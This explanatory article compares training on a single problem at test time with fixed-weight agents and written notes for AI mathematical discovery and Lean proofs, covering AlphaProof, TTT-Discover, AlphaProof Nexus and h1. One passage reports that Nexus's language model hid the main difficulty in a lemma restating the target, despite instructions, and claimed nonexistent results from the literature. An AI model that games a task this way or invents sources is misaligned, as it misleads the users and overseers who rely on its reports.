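R is the score of a solution and β controls how much the best scores count. Suppose one model always writes solutions that score 0.6, while another scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The first has the better average, 0.6 against 0.1. With β = 10, the second objective is 6.0 for the first model and about 7.7 for the second, so training would favour the second. This change is less useful for AlphaProof. If Lean accepts or rejects each proof of a single statement, both objectives are higher for whichever network succeeds more often.

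TTT-Discover set new records on almost every problem the team tried. On an Erdős problem about overlapping sets, where lower is better, the best human bound was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches with frozen language models, had lowered it to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It also cut the running time of a program for one type of GPU from 4,531 to 2,198 microseconds. The earlier records by AI systems relied on closed frontier models, so training helped a weaker model outperform stronger ones that did not train.

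Another option, which takes even less compute, is to train a different model from the one that writes the solutions. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model learns during the problem to suggest high-level changes, and a much larger model turns them into complete solutions without being trained on the problem.

| System | What it trains | What it practises on | Source of reward | What happens to the weights |
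|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A network with 3 billion weights | The target and its variants | Lean | The next hard problem starts from the main-training weights |
| TTRL | Language models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights | All the questions in a benchmark | The model's most common answer | The researchers also tested them on other benchmarks |
| LADDER, on exam problems | A language model with 7 billion weights | Variants of the exam problems | Presumably a check of each answer | Unclear |
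| Aristotle | A network with over 200 billion weights | The target and lemmas for its proof | Lean | Probably specific to one problem |
| TTT-Discover | A small addition to a large language model | One problem | A program that scores each solution | The run returns a solution, not a model |

### Olympiad gold with and without training on the problem

Aristotle proved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold level, with solutions in ordinary language that human judges marked. *Aristotle* describes this version of Deep Think as fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning, which is general training like AlphaProof's main training. OpenAI reached gold level with a general-purpose reasoning model. None of these systems solved the sixth problem.

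The 2025 results therefore don't suggest that a system had to train on each problem to reach gold, or that such training was enough to solve the hardest problem. The training may still have helped Aristotle, because its proofs had to satisfy Lean, a stricter requirement than writing a solution for a judge.

A language model can find the mathematical idea first and another system can write the Lean proof later, so there is no need to search for both at once. For example, Aletheia, an agent that uses Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case of Erdős problem 1051, which concerns whether certain infinite sums are irrational. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that then turned a paper on the problem into 8,513 lines of Lean with 111 lemmas and theorems.

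### Four versions of AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind combined the two approaches in AlphaProof Nexus, the system by Tsoukalas and colleagues that sends gaps in draft proofs to AlphaProof. They built four versions of it, called agents A to D:

| | Each attempt works alone | Attempts share a pool of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No AlphaProof | Agent A (basic) | Agent C |
| With AlphaProof | Agent B | Agent D (full) |

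In agent A, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean file. After every edit, Lean reports any errors and the model tries to fix them. If the model ends a session without a complete proof, it leaves notes in the file for the next session. Its instructions suggest studying special cases and trying to prove "generalizations, specializations, or variants of the problem statement". AlphaProof trains on the same kinds of statement, but Gemini uses them as lemmas or for ideas while its weights stay the same.

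Agent B can also send gaps to AlphaProof. Agent C keeps drafts from ten parallel workers in a shared pool. A cheaper language model ranks the drafts, because Lean can't determine which of two incomplete proofs is more promising, and the workers mostly continue from the highest-ranked ones. Agent D has both features.

Agent D's work on Erdős problem 125 shows how the model and AlphaProof work together. The problem involves two sets of whole numbers: sums of distinct powers of 3 and sums of distinct powers of 4. It asks whether the numbers formed by adding one member of each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to every large limit. The model's first draft left four steps unproved, and AlphaProof proved three. The fourth was nearly the whole problem. The model then split it into smaller claims, including one that some powers of 3 and 4 are very close together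 and another that the sums leave large gaps near such points. AlphaProof proved all of them, which showed that the answer is no.

In Nexus, AlphaProof did not need to adapt to the problem because the language model had divided the work into pieces that AlphaProof could already prove. All AlphaProof calls used search with fixed weights, so none of the Nexus results came from test-time RL.

The team ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements at the time. It solved nine, or 2.5%, including two questions from 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Each Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars to attempt. At $300 each, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per proof including the failures.

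Agent D often failed because the model put the main difficulty into one lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, despite instructions not to. In other failures, the model relied on nonexistent results that it claimed were in the literature.

After these runs, the team tested all four agents on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent also proved all nine. Agent D was two to five times cheaper than the agents without a shared pool on two difficult problems, 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others in the main comparison. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent saved money on two of the six problems in that comparison and made little difference on the other four.

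The team chose the nine problems from those agent D had solved, so the test couldn't reveal any that the basic agent would solve but agent D would not. This makes the basic agent's result more impressive. But the team gave the basic agent 100 attempts at each problem and counted them in groups of up to ten, so a single attempt was less reliable than the result suggests.

The language model mattered far more than the rest of the system. When the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. The better of the two smaller models solved none even when it could call AlphaProof. AlphaProof's search, which failed on all nine by itself, had about 64 TPU-hours per problem, roughly a nineteenth of the smaller test-time RL budget.

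### Notes instead of new weights

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) takes the simple design further. It gives a language model a Lean file, immediate error messages and tools for searching Mathlib, but no fixed plan for building a proof. After a certain number of steps, or a failed submission, a language model summarizes the work so far, including what Lean has confirmed, what went wrong and which lemmas seem useful. The prover then continues from that summary.

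They compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus using the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five open Erdős problems that h1, agent A and agent D had all solved at least once:

| System | Solve rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, agent D | 76% | $317 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, agent A, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The cost of h1 rises to $138 when failed attempts are included. The comparison leaves out problem 125, where all 16 of h1's attempts ended because Lean ran out of time. Agent D did better than both simple systems on that problem, so its extra parts still have some value.

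Simple systems have since become able to solve competition problems cheaply. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, h1 proved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad for about $8 each. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. The other two took further attempts, which brought the average cost to about $18 per problem. Moalla and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen solutions to the older Putnam problems in its training, but that wouldn't explain the Olympiad result, because GPT-5.6 Sol was released before the contest.

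AlphaProof's test-time RL costs at least $2,600 per problem, and AlphaProof solved at most two thirds of the Putnam problems in any subject. This is better seen as evidence of progress in language models than as evidence against training on each problem, because AlphaProof's network is much smaller and dates from 2024.

The h1 paper compares h1 with AlphaProof on 100 conjectures with known solutions, but AlphaProof did not use test-time RL in that test. h1 matched AlphaProof's 50 proofs with a cheap open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at a cost limit of less than $0.30 per problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that AlphaProof, using only search, solved 43.1% of the problems with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000. That is about 1.4 percentage points per doubling, so a much longer search would probably not have closed the gap to h1's best result of 78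 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The summaries in h1 provide some of the benefit that test-time RL gets through training. They raised the number of PutnamBench problems that DeepSeek V4 Flash solved from 554 to 598. With them, a model can keep working for days. One successful attempt lasted 95 hours, longer than the three days AlphaProof spent on its slowest Olympiad problems.

Written notes have limits too. Out of 100 Putnam problems, h1 with Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 when it summarised after every step, 72 when it summarised every ten steps and 60 when it summarised every 200. Frequent summaries discard too much, while a very long record seems to be harder for the model to use. Training doesn't have this particular limit, because a network can learn from millions of proofs without rereading them.

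### When training on one problem still pays

Whether notes are enough depends partly on whether the lesson can be put into words. The hint about ab + 1 that let a language model solve P2 of the 2024 Olympiad fits on one line. It would be much harder to write down how to choose good hints for `nlinarith` in hundreds of slightly different inequalities. A network is more likely to learn this from many examples, which variants can provide.

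Training also seems to help most when the model is weak compared with the problem. Most of the large measured gains come from models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. A stronger language model may already be able to use methods that a small one has to learn, which would explain why, in Nexus, replacing the model made more difference than adding AlphaProof. But TTT-Discover improved on the results of stronger models by training a model with about 120 billion weights, so model size alone doesn't determine whether training helps.

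TTT-Discover's problems also gave a score for every attempt, so the model could learn from the first step, and a slightly better solution was useful even if it was not the best possible. Training to prove a single theorem is riskier, because a run that fails to prove it leaves the user with little except proofs of variants.

Test-time RL is worth the money only if it is more likely to solve a problem than spending the same amount on more attempts. At h1's average of $138 per attempt, the $2,600 for the smaller test-time RL budget would pay for about 19 attempts. At least one would succeed 62% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, but less than 2% of the time if each had a one in a thousand chance. In the second case, a much lower success rate would be enough to justify the training.

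Training on each problem also requires access to a model's weights. Developers who use a closed model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro through an online service can write better instructions or tools for it, but they usually can't retrain it as they wish. This partly explains why so many successful systems keep their weights fixed. TTT-Discover needed an open model. The approach in *Evolving in Thought Space* can avoid this constraint because only its small guidance model has to be trainable.

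No published experiment compares the Lean proofs that the same strong language model produces on the same budget with fixed weights and with training on the target problem. DeepMind could run this comparison on 30 of the 344 Erdős problems that agent D failed to solve. AlphaProof's test-time RL would cost about $78,000 at the smaller budget, and DeepMind could spend the same amount on longer attempts by the basic agent. It would be better to start with problems where agent D left only one or two gaps, because agent D solved only 2.5% of the original set and both methods might otherwise fail on all 30.
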